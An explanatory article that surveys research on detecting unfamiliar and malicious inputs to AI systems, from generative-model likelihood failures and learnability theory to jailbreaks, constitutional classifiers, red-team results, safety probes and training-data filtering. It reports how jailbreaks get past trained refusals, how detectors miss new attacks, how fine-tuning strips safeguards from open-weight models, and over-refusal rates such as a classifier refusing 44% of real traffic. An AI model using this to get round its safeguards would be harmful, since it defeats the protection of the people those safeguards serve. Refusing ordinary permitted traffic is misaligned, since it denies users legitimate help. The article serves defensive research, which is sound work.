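An operator who can't describe attacks in advance might try keeping a record of past requests, measuring how much each new one differs from them, and flagging the ones that differ most. Network administrators have long used this approach to detect intruders, because it needs no examples of attacks and might catch new kinds. But it works only if a program can recognise unfamiliar inputs and if those inputs are usually malicious. Most of the research concerns recognition, which turned out to be harder than it looks.

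### Foreign pictures with high probabilities

A generative model learns p(x), the probability of each possible input x, from examples. A language model is one kind, because multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole message. Since the 1990s, researchers had suggested using generative models to screen inputs and reject any with a low p(x).

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at DeepMind tried this on pictures. The team trained one model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They trained another on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each value in a picture using the model's probabilities.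 A lower number means the model assigns the picture a higher probability.

| Model trained on | Its training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Foreign pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models gave higher probabilities to pictures of an unfamiliar kind than to their own training pictures. House numbers scored higher than new CIFAR-10 pictures of animals or vehicles by about 3,300 bits per picture, or just over one bit for each of a picture's 3,072 values. A filter that rejected improbable inputs would therefore have rejected dogs and trucks and accepted house numbers.

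The whole range of scores for house numbers had shifted upwards, so a few odd pictures did not cause the effect. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and stopping training early did not help. In the reverse case, however, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher probabilities to pictures of animals and vehicles.

In one family of models, the average and variance of the pixel values explain the effect. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they lie close to the centre of the distribution the model learned. Plain inputs are easy to predict, even when the training data contains nothing like them. The clothing model gave a completely black picture the highest probability of any input tested.

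### Checking for inputs that are too probable

A year later, the same team proposed a remedy based on the typical set, information theorists' term for the sequences one can realistically expect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and somebody tosses it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, but we would almost certainly never see it, because there are vastly more sequences with about 600 heads. Those sequences make up the typical set, so someone who saw 1,000 heads would be right to suspect a different coin.

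Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that the house numbers are like the 1,000 heads. The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave them high probabilities but never produced anything resembling them when it generated pictures. Their test therefore flags inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. A batch of inputs passes if

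| (average of −log p(x) over the batch) − H | ≤ ε

Here H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. The researchers chose ε by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from familiar data kept out of training, then finding the value at which about 99% of those batches would pass.

The test detected the foreign pictures in several cases where the simpler method had failed, but its success varied drastically between types of model, even on the same pair of picture sets. It can be run on one input at a time, but a small difference is easier to see in an average over many inputs, and someone screening requests has to judge each one separately.

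The test's main weakness is that it can't detect foreign inputs whose typical set lies inside the model's own. This matters more for language models because more varied training data gives a model a larger typical set, which is more likely to include the foreign inputs. A model trained on a large part of the web has an enormous typical set, so the test would probably miss many of them.

### What a familiarity score leaves out

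Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no improvement in p(x) would solve the problem. A detector needs the probability that an input is foreign, given what it looks like. By Bayes' rule, this increases with the ratio

p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)

A model of familiar inputs supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an input if it is familiar. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and foreign ones are scattered equally widely around 2. An accurate model of the familiar numbers is centred on 0 and gives −2 and 2 the same probability, so a detector based on it gives them the same score, although 2 is much more likely than −2 to be foreign. A model centred far to the left, say on −1,000, would describe the familiar numbers very badly, but its probabilities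 would fall steadily from left to right, which is the best possible order for finding the foreign ones. A designer would have to know beforehand that the foreign numbers were on the right to choose that model.

Many detectors use a classifier instead of a generative model and flag inputs that it classifies with low confidence. Li and colleagues tested this on a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on. With the threshold set to accept 95% of these familiar examples, the detector also accepted more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another, which is hardly better than accepting inputs at random. A classifier can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar input and low confidence to a familiar one that is ambiguous.

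One of those datasets contained the same kind of task in a different style of writing, and most users would want a model to handle it. Designers try to make models work on new accents, handwriting and phrasing, which partly means making them respond as they would to familiar inputs. That makes it harder to detect novelty from their responses. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be unsure about a wide range of outside pictures. It got better at detecting most kinds of outside picture, but its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10%.

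The obvious alternative is to give the classifier examples of foreign inputs and a category called "anything else". Li and colleagues trained one to tell keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the third category. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. A detector trained on known attacks may have the same limitation, catching new attacks that resemble the old ones and missing the rest.

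### When detection can be learned

These failures might only mean that nobody has found the right method yet. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether a right method could exist. In their setting, a detector learns from examples of a familiar distribution, D_in. Once it is in use, it receives inputs from the mixture

(1 − π)D_in + πD_out

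where D_out is a foreign distribution and π is the share of inputs that come from it. The detector has no examples from D_out during training, and nobody tells it what π is. Detection is learnable if some method gets as close as one likes to the lowest possible error, given enough familiar examples, for every pair of distributions under consideration and every π.

This is impossible in general when the two distributions overlap. Suppose the same message can come from either the familiar source or the foreign one. A detector makes fewer mistakes by accepting the message if foreign inputs are rare, and by flagging it if they are common. The training examples contain no information about π, the proportion of foreign inputs, so any fixed choice will be wrong for some values. Fang and colleagues show that a rule that works for every value of π would have to achieve the lowest possible error on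 familiar and foreign inputs at once. The lowest possible error is zero for each type separately, because a detector can accept everything or flag everything, but no rule can achieve zero error on both when the distributions overlap.

Similar impossibility results hold for detectors that only rank inputs from most to least familiar, even though the value of π no longer matters.

Removing the overlap is not enough either. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector can draw only boundaries of limited complexity, there will be some pair of distributions that it can't separate. Fang and colleagues found several conditions under which detection becomes learnable:

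- There are finitely many possible inputs, the two distributions don't overlap, and the detector is flexible enough to draw almost any boundary.
- There are finitely many possible familiar distributions, and for each of them one rule comes close to the lowest error on the familiar inputs and on every foreign distribution that might accompany it.
- The foreign inputs are far from the familiar ones, as when pictures differ clearly in both subject and style.

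Limiting the length of requests meets the requirement of finitely many inputs, but there are still too many for this to help much. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. A detector that could assume nothing about how requests resemble one another would have to see almost every familiar request before it could safely accept them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

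Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought this picture too pessimistic, because detectors often do reasonably well in practice. They distinguished uniform from non-uniform learnability. Under uniform learnability, one can say in advance how many examples will be enough, whatever the distributions. Under non-uniform learnability, the method still eventually produces an accurate detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the data. The table shows what they proved under different assumptions.

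| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and foreign inputs never coincide | No | No |
| They are always more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited, known size |
| They never coincide, and the probabilities of one kind change smoothly from place to place | Yes | Yes, with the same limit on size |
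| They never coincide, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the familiar inputs are spread out instead of concentrated on the region's edge | Yes | No |

If the minimum distance between familiar and foreign inputs is known, a detector can simply accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if one knows only that the two kinds never coincide, and a share α of inputs is foreign, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). For α = 10%, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that accepts everything. The result also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection would be learnable whenever a perfect detector existed within a class simple enough for ordinary learning.

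Whether these positive results apply to requests depends on how one measures the distance between two texts. Spam and linguistics messages may have been far enough apart for the results to apply. But users can send a general assistant almost any request between the clearly harmless and the clearly harmful, and changing a single word can make a harmless request harmful.

An operator can try to keep up by updating the record of familiar inputs from live traffic, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a proof that this has limits when nobody labels the traffic. The mix of inputs may change because ordinary users have changed their habits or because foreign inputs have arrived, and the operator can't always tell which from unlabelled data. A detector that adapts to the change may treat the foreign inputs as normal, while one that doesn't adapt will flag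 more and more ordinary users.

### Unfamiliar and malicious are different properties

None of these theorems is about harm. D_out can be any source other than the one that supplied the training data, such as a different camera, a new product or a user who writes in Greek. Even with a perfect detector of inputs from D_out, an operator would still have to find out which of them were malicious, and the detector would accept every malicious request that resembled normal use.

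The theory becomes relevant to malice if D_in stands for benign requests and D_out for malicious ones, but the two distributions then overlap, which is the hardest case. A bank's staff and a fraudster may both ask for an email telling customers to confirm their account details. If the wording is identical, no amount of data about wording will tell the two requests apart, and an operator would need other evidence, such as who is asking.

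Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, provide some evidence that unfamiliarity and malice can occur separately in inputs to language models. They measured unfamiliarity with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Unfamiliar inputs tend to activate more features and to make the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity less accurate.

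The researchers trained a small model on simple stories without typing errors, then gave it stories with an error in every word. The average number of active features rose by nearly 30%. Typing errors also made larger models less accurate. When 5% of the words in exam questions contained an error, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.1% to 74.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. People who type badly or write in a second language make such errors without any bad intent.

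Suresh and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model do something it has been trained to refuse. Successful jailbreaks activated more features than unsuccessful ones. All of these prompts were adversarial, so the result does not show how jailbreaks compare with honest requests, which the researchers did not set out to study. But the experiments do show that a harmless input can register as unfamiliar and that adversarial prompts can differ widely in how unfamiliar they are.

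Unfamiliarity may still have other uses. The falls in accuracy suggest that a model's answer to a strange input needs more checking, whoever sent the input. Suresh and colleagues also found that the stories with the highest unfamiliarity scores were the most useful for training their small model to cope with typing errors. Both uses treat a strange input as a sign that the model may fail, and the evidence supports this better than it supports treating the input as a sign that the user is dangerous.

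### The blurred boundary of the familiar

Anyone could check whether a new message resembled the 2,893 messages used to train a mail filter. It is hard to say what would count as out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the web, so Suresh and colleagues used a small model trained on typo-free stories instead. Web training data probably includes typing errors, Greek, legal contracts and recipes, along with many mixtures of them, so familiarity is a matter of degree and few inputs are entirely new to the model.

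Training on web text also makes malicious requests more familiar to a model. The web contains scam letters, articles about them and advice on how to recognise them. A request to write one may therefore be ordinary relative to the training text, while a harmless request for a crossword in Ottoman Turkish may be very rare. A record of an assistant's traffic would also be incomplete, because many real requests are each made only rarely.

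### Restricting a model to one domain

Operators can restore a clear boundary between normal and abnormal requests by limiting what the model is used for. A company may use a language model only to answer questions about its own products, or divide the work among several specialised agents. It can then collect examples of the requests each agent should handle and treat the rest as out of scope. This gives the operator a narrower definition of a normal request, even though the underlying model was trained on much of the web.

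Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested two ways of doing this with Google's Gemma 2 models. Their own method also uses sparse autoencoders. It records the ten strongest features at each of the layers through which the model processes text. It then counts how often a feature at one layer occurs with a feature at the next, using only in-scope examples. A new request gets a high score if its combinations were rare or absent in those examples.

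They compared this with an existing method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on in-scope text, then compares the probabilities that the copy and the original give to a request. The original model can stand in for text in general, so this method partly supplies the ratio that Li and colleagues say is needed. A plain, repetitive message is probable under both models, so its plainness has little effect on the ratio.

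The table shows how many in-scope texts each method would wrongly flag if it were set to catch 95% of out-of-scope texts. The figures are for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

| In scope | Out of scope | Feature method | Comparison of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 33.6% | 1.7% |
| Requests about music, books and films | Requests about weather and restaurants | 31.5% | 8.7% |
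| News on one topic | News on three other topics (average of four tests) | 47% | 75% |
| Requests of 150 listed kinds | Requests of any other kind | 48.3% | 64.4% |

The older method separates newsgroup posts from film reviews almost perfectly. But these differ in style and length as well as subject, so this is the easy case the theory allows for. The last row is closer to an assistant's work, since the 150 kinds of request range from banking to mechanical repairs. To catch 95% of the other requests there, an operator would have to reject about half of the legitimate ones. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features cannot separate 150 such narrow purposes. The smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, did even worse with the feature method, wrongly flagging 83.3% of legitimate requests.

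Some of the errors are hard to call errors because the news categories overlap. When the researchers trained the feature method on business news, the technology articles it accepted most confidently were mostly about earnings and markets, including one on a computer maker's quarterly loss. When they trained it on technology news, it accepted business articles about new messaging software and a faster mobile network. A better detector could not remove all of these cases.

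Restricting an assistant to one domain improves security mainly by limiting what users can ask for. None of the out-of-scope texts in these tests was an attack, and someone who asks a banking assistant about the weather probably means no harm. A thief trying to empty somebody else's account would make a request well within the assistant's scope. The operator can handle out-of-scope requests gently, such as by passing them to another agent, so a false positive does less harm than an accusation would. Shaheen and Mendelson warn that errors may still affect some groups of users more than others, and recommend combining domain restriction with other safeguards.

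### A million requests

Even a detector trained to look for malice will make more mistakes on kinds of requests it has rarely seen. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and that its detector catches 95 of those. Of the benign requests, 90% are of familiar kinds, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The other 10% are unfamiliar, and it wrongly flags 5% of those. The detector therefore flags about 5,000 unfamiliar benign requests and 900 familiar ones, along with the 95 malicious ones.

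| Kind of request | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Benign and familiar | 899,910 | 0.1% | about 900 |
| Benign and unfamiliar | 99,990 | 5% | about 5,000 |

The detector raises about 5,900 false alarms, and about 85% of them come from the 10% of benign requests that are unfamiliar. Only 95 of the roughly 6,000 total alarms are real, which is less than 2%. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 200 hours to check them all. If the operator instead blocked every flagged request, a harmless unfamiliar request would be 50 times as likely to be blocked as a harmless familiar one.

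As with the spam filter, the low base rate causes much of this. If 1% of requests were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 62% of the alarms would be real. The usage studies did not establish the real base rate, and attackers could change it by sending thousands of requests in a day.

Computer security had the same problem long before language models. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the rate of false alarms limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than the share of attacks it catches. Course slides from UBC (2012) illustrate this with a system that produces a million log records a day and has one security officer. The system has one or two intrusions a day, and each leaves about ten records. With two intrusions, a detector that caught all 20 records and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would give the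 officer about 1,000 false alarms a day.

Suppose, as the best case for detection, that all 100 malicious requests in the invented figures are unfamiliar. Flagging every unfamiliar request would then catch every attack, along with 99,990 harmless requests. About one in 1,000 flagged requests would be malicious, compared with one in 10,000 of all requests. An unfamiliar request would therefore be ten times as likely to be malicious as a request chosen at random, but still very unlikely to be. In practice the increase would be smaller, since some attackers make ordinary-looking requests, and more would do so once they learned that strange ones attract attention.

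A tenfold increase is still useful as one clue among several, and ignoring unfamiliar requests would give attackers an easy way to avoid detection. But for half of its alarms to be real, the detector in this example could raise only 95 false ones, or about one in every 10,500 benign requests. Even if it never made a mistake on a familiar request, it would have to cut its false positive rate on unfamiliar ones from 5% to about 0.1%, and it has the fewest examples of those to learn from.

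## Filters in front of general-purpose models, 2022 to 2026

Companies that run general-purpose models have three main ways to stop malicious requests, which they often combine. They can train a detector on labelled attacks, have a language model judge each request against a written policy, or train the main model to refuse. These defences are meant to detect malice, not just unfamiliarity, but they all have to work on requests that were not in their training data.

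A trained detector learns from labelled examples, as the junk-mail filter of 1998 did, but it uses a neural network instead of word counts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a detector never receives the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples. It must then apply the inferred policy to new attacks and new kinds of harmless request.

A policy-reading classifier is a language model that receives a policy along with the request and decides whether the request breaks the rules. The operator writes the policy in ordinary language. This defence uses the model's zero-shot ability, so a gaming forum could write a rule about posts on cheating and use it the same day, without collecting examples. The classifier has to generalise to policies it was not trained on as well as to new requests.

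Developers train the main model to refuse by showing it harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. The same model judges each request and carries out the ones it accepts, so an attacker can't exploit a difference in understanding between a separate filter and the model. But the refusals have to extend to everything the model can do, and the FLAN experiments had shown that a model can do more than its developers trained it to do.

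### Abilities that safety training does not reach

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusals fail. The first is mismatched generalization. Pre-training uses a much larger and more varied collection of text than safety training, so a model can understand and answer some harmful requests that it has not learned to refuse. The second is competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse.

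Likewise, if a separate filter is less capable than the main model, the model may understand some requests that the filter does not. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They expected that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse if safety training did not expand too.

The researchers designed attacks around the two ideas, and these succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried on the leading models of 2023. This is good evidence that the models' refusals were fragile, but weaker evidence for their explanation, because the researchers could only guess what the companies' safety training had left out, and some of the attacks relied on competing objectives.

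In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts, all disguised requests for information about chemical weapons. They kept only those that got a harmful answer from a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, which showed that a model could understand them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, relying on its trained refusals, blocked only 14% of them, though it would have refused far more undisguised requests. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also trained a model on attacks that had worked, but the improvement did not reliably carry over between settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

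Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that the difficulty may lie partly in safety itself. They studied agents that learn by copying a teacher on some tasks and then have to do others. Their theory concerns a simple control problem in which a matrix Q describes the task and K(Q) is the best way of doing it. They compare how sharply K changes when the task changes, using the Lipschitz constant:

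Lip(K) = the largest possible value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

A large constant means that two similar tasks can require very different behaviour, so practice on one may help little with the other. For example, the best routes to two neighbouring houses are usually almost the same, but if a flooded road lies between the houses, the safe routes may be very different. Slutzky and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, the constant can be larger by any factor when the controller must also withstand disturbances.

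They then trained agents, including a simulated drone and a Llama 3.2 language model doing customer-relations work, to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks. Safety here meant avoiding and handling hazards while doing a legitimate job. Refusing a malicious user is a different skill, so the result supports the hypothesis only by analogy.

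There is also evidence that restraint can generalise. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes a model trained to do profitable work without exceeding its permissions. On 24 new tasks it committed fewer profitable violations, even when the researchers reworded the permission. Training used one overall allowance, but the restraint extended to tests in which each account had its own limit. When the researchers widened the permission, the model used the extra allowance, so it had not simply become more cautious overall. These tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks, so the restraint might not appear in very different work.

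### Detectors on data from a new source

A separate detector can fail to generalise even when its test results look nearly perfect. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections of malicious and benign prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all. The detectors were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. Fomin first tested them in the usual way, on prompts held back from the same collections they had trained on. In the second test, each detector trained on all but one of the collections and then classified the prompts in the one left out. Google similarly withheld whole clusters of tasks from FLAN's training.

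The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, meaning the probe scored the benign prompt higher about 9% of the time instead of 0.4%. Across four language models, AUC fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

The detectors had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the collections contained only attacks and five contained only benign text, such as old company emails, so a detector could get the right answer by identifying the collection. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the collection, and it was right 96.6% of the time. This explained only part of the gap, which remained in collections that mixed attacks with benign text. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, did not close it. But 0.912 is far above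 the 0.5 of random guessing, so the probes had also learned something about attacks in general.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a larger fall in accuracy among detectors that anyone can download. The best of ten classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Another detector lost 6.5 points. Young suspects that some developers had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, because many presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work, so the study can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. It also provides little evidence about false positives on new requests, because only 10 of the 145 were benign. A detector that blocked everything would have scored 93% on these prompts.

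### Judging by a written policy

A language model that reads the policy can depend less on examples. *Llama Guard* (2023) was an early sign of this. It describes a language model that Meta trained to classify requests and answers under Meta's own policy, and it reports a test on messages that OpenAI had labelled under a different one. Zero-shot, the model did about as well as OpenAI's own moderation tool, which had been trained on the same kind of data. With worked examples in the prompt, it could do better.

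OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, writes out its reasoning about the policy before it decides. In the hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the model received several policies at once and had to apply every one correctly to a message. The larger version did so for 46.3% of messages, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. As with GPT-3's sums, a single mistake made the whole answer wrong, so the model's accuracy on each policy was probably much higher.

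The model with extra training had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public sets of messages, where F1 compares the messages it flagged with the harmful ones. The general model scored 80.4% and 76.7% without that training, so it already had most of the ability. These figures don't include the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, which an operator would need to know before using the model to block requests.

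OpenAI acknowledges that a detector trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of computing power, and in some of OpenAI's recent launches its internal policy-reading system used as much as 16% of the total. For subjects such as biology, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and sends only that content to the slower system.

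One way to combine the two approaches is to train a language model to classify under one policy and then give it another. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tried this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They trained a model to say whether a user wanted help with a cyberattack, then asked it whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous. It improved 75% as much as a model trained directly on the second question, so it had evidently learned something broader than the first policy.

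But training could also make a model ignore the policy. One model correctly identified whether a user was French before it was trained on harmful conversations, but afterwards it tended to say yes when the conversation was harmful. Another, trained only to identify cyberattacks, began flagging chemical harm and misinformation when the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger largely corrected both faults by then training the models on ordinary instructions, which slightly reduced their accuracy on the original task.

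### Catching attacks in real traffic

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are detectors trained on data generated from a written policy, or constitution, that lists forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the constitution forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of school chemistry. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, and other programs translate, reword and disguise them. The developers then train one detector to check requests and another to check the protected model's answers.

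The first version was hard to defeat but refused about 44% of real traffic, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, among other changes. With the new detectors, the system blocked more than 95% of the 5,681 disguised requests, compared with 14% for trained refusals alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Detectors built the same way for a broader policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

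These results suggest that a safeguard need not be as sophisticated as the model it protects. The detectors were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected. They did better than Sonnet itself when the researchers prompted it to act as the judge, whether zero-shot or with 32 examples. Extra training in one subject seems to have mattered more than general ability. Larger detectors were still more robust and, when judging requests, lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks.

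The emphasis on permitted content has spread to other detectors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a detector whose written rules protect uses such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. Its training data includes harmless examples built to resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, so the detector can't rely on topic alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Anthropic's system. Red-teamers, who were paid to attack each version, tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

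| System | Red-team attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One detector that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small detector, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then the probe and a detector together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

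The clearest gain is in the amount of computation needed. In the last system, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger detector, so a false alarm from the probe uses some computing time but doesn't block anyone. The improvement in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities, and finding only one could partly be luck. The red-teamers' questions and payments also changed between some of the rounds.

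The paper doesn't report how many of the refused exchanges were malicious. With a refusal rate of 0.05% and the base rate in the earlier invented example, at least four in five refusals would be false positives.

Weapons are also a fairly narrow subject that most users never ask about. Malicious requests are harder to detect in computer security, because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested detectors for cyberattacks. Their tests included benign questions that look suspicious, such as how a famous data breach happened. The table shows some of their results. The first three rows are language models prompted with what to look for, and the last two are probes.

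| Detector | Ordinary short requests flagged | Ordinary long requests flagged | Benign security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Simple probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
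| Redesigned probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Every detector flagged benign security questions many times more often than ordinary short requests. A security teacher would therefore be flagged far more often than most people, which would not show in the overall refusal rate. Kramár and colleagues deliberately accepted this when they set the probes' sensitivity, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times as bad as one on a suspicious-looking question and ten times as bad as a missed attack.

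The simple probe is an example of a filter that fails on input the main model can handle. It was trained only on short prompts, and it averaged its score over the whole text. In a prompt of several hundred thousand words, mostly harmless computer code, a short harmful request hardly changes the average. The redesigned probe was trained on the same short prompts but looked for the most suspicious short stretch of text, and it missed only 3% of the long attacks. The change in design achieved this without a more capable detector or new data. Another variant missed no long attacks, but it flagged 82% of ordinary long requests.

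Combining detectors also helped. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for Flash alone, though the margins of error overlapped, and the cost was about a fiftieth as much. Google has since deployed such probes. The researchers warn that the probes do little against attackers who keep adapting.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows how to construct language models for which no efficient outside filter can distinguish prompts designed to cause harm from benign ones. Checking the output is also infeasible in some cases. This is a more extreme form of the gap that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described, since the model can act on something in the prompt that the filter lacks the computing power to find. The proof concerns specially built models and doesn't show that Claude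 or Gemini behaves this way. It also assumes that the filter can't access the model's internals, so it doesn't directly apply to probes, which read the model's internal activity.

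## 2025 and 2026: narrowing what a model learns

Refusal training and detectors try to stop people from using a model's harmful abilities but leave those abilities in place. Web text gives a model both useful and dangerous abilities. Some researchers act earlier with pre-training data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training text so that the model never learns it. If a model never acquires an ability, nobody can get it to use that ability, however they word the request.

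This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. People who run such a model on their own computers can leave out the detectors or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, which usually takes a few hundred training steps at most. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, argues that refusal training and input filters are plausible safeguards only where people use a model through an interface its developer monitors.

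Filtering the training text still requires a classifier, which can produce false positives and false negatives like any other detector. But it sorts a fixed collection of documents before anyone uses the model, so a false positive removes one document from the training data, whereas a false positive from a detector screening a live assistant's inputs turns away a user.

### A model that never read about a subject

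In the paper behind the blog post, also called *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they removed text about a part of biology that has both medical and military uses. They tested the models' knowledge of it with public multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but tend to go with dangerous expertise.

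Their filter can work in two stages. The first searches each document for words from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. If a document contains at least two of these words, a small classifier determines whether to keep it. More than 90% of documents are kept without going to the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two listed words, or 8.42% of the pre-training documents. The weak version differed only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it used the classifier to keep some of these documents. This reduced the share removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%.

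Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the four-option questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and checked to which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple choice. The researchers found no drop in scores on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

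They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted substantially, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid this safeguard, while the same training had no such effect on the filtered models.

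Filtering the training data limits what a model learns, but the model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the summary. An agent that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what its training left out. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model, so the model may add little help. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied passages, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

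The team also trained models on deliberately false documents about the subject. This didn't suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned the questions' vocabulary from the documents.

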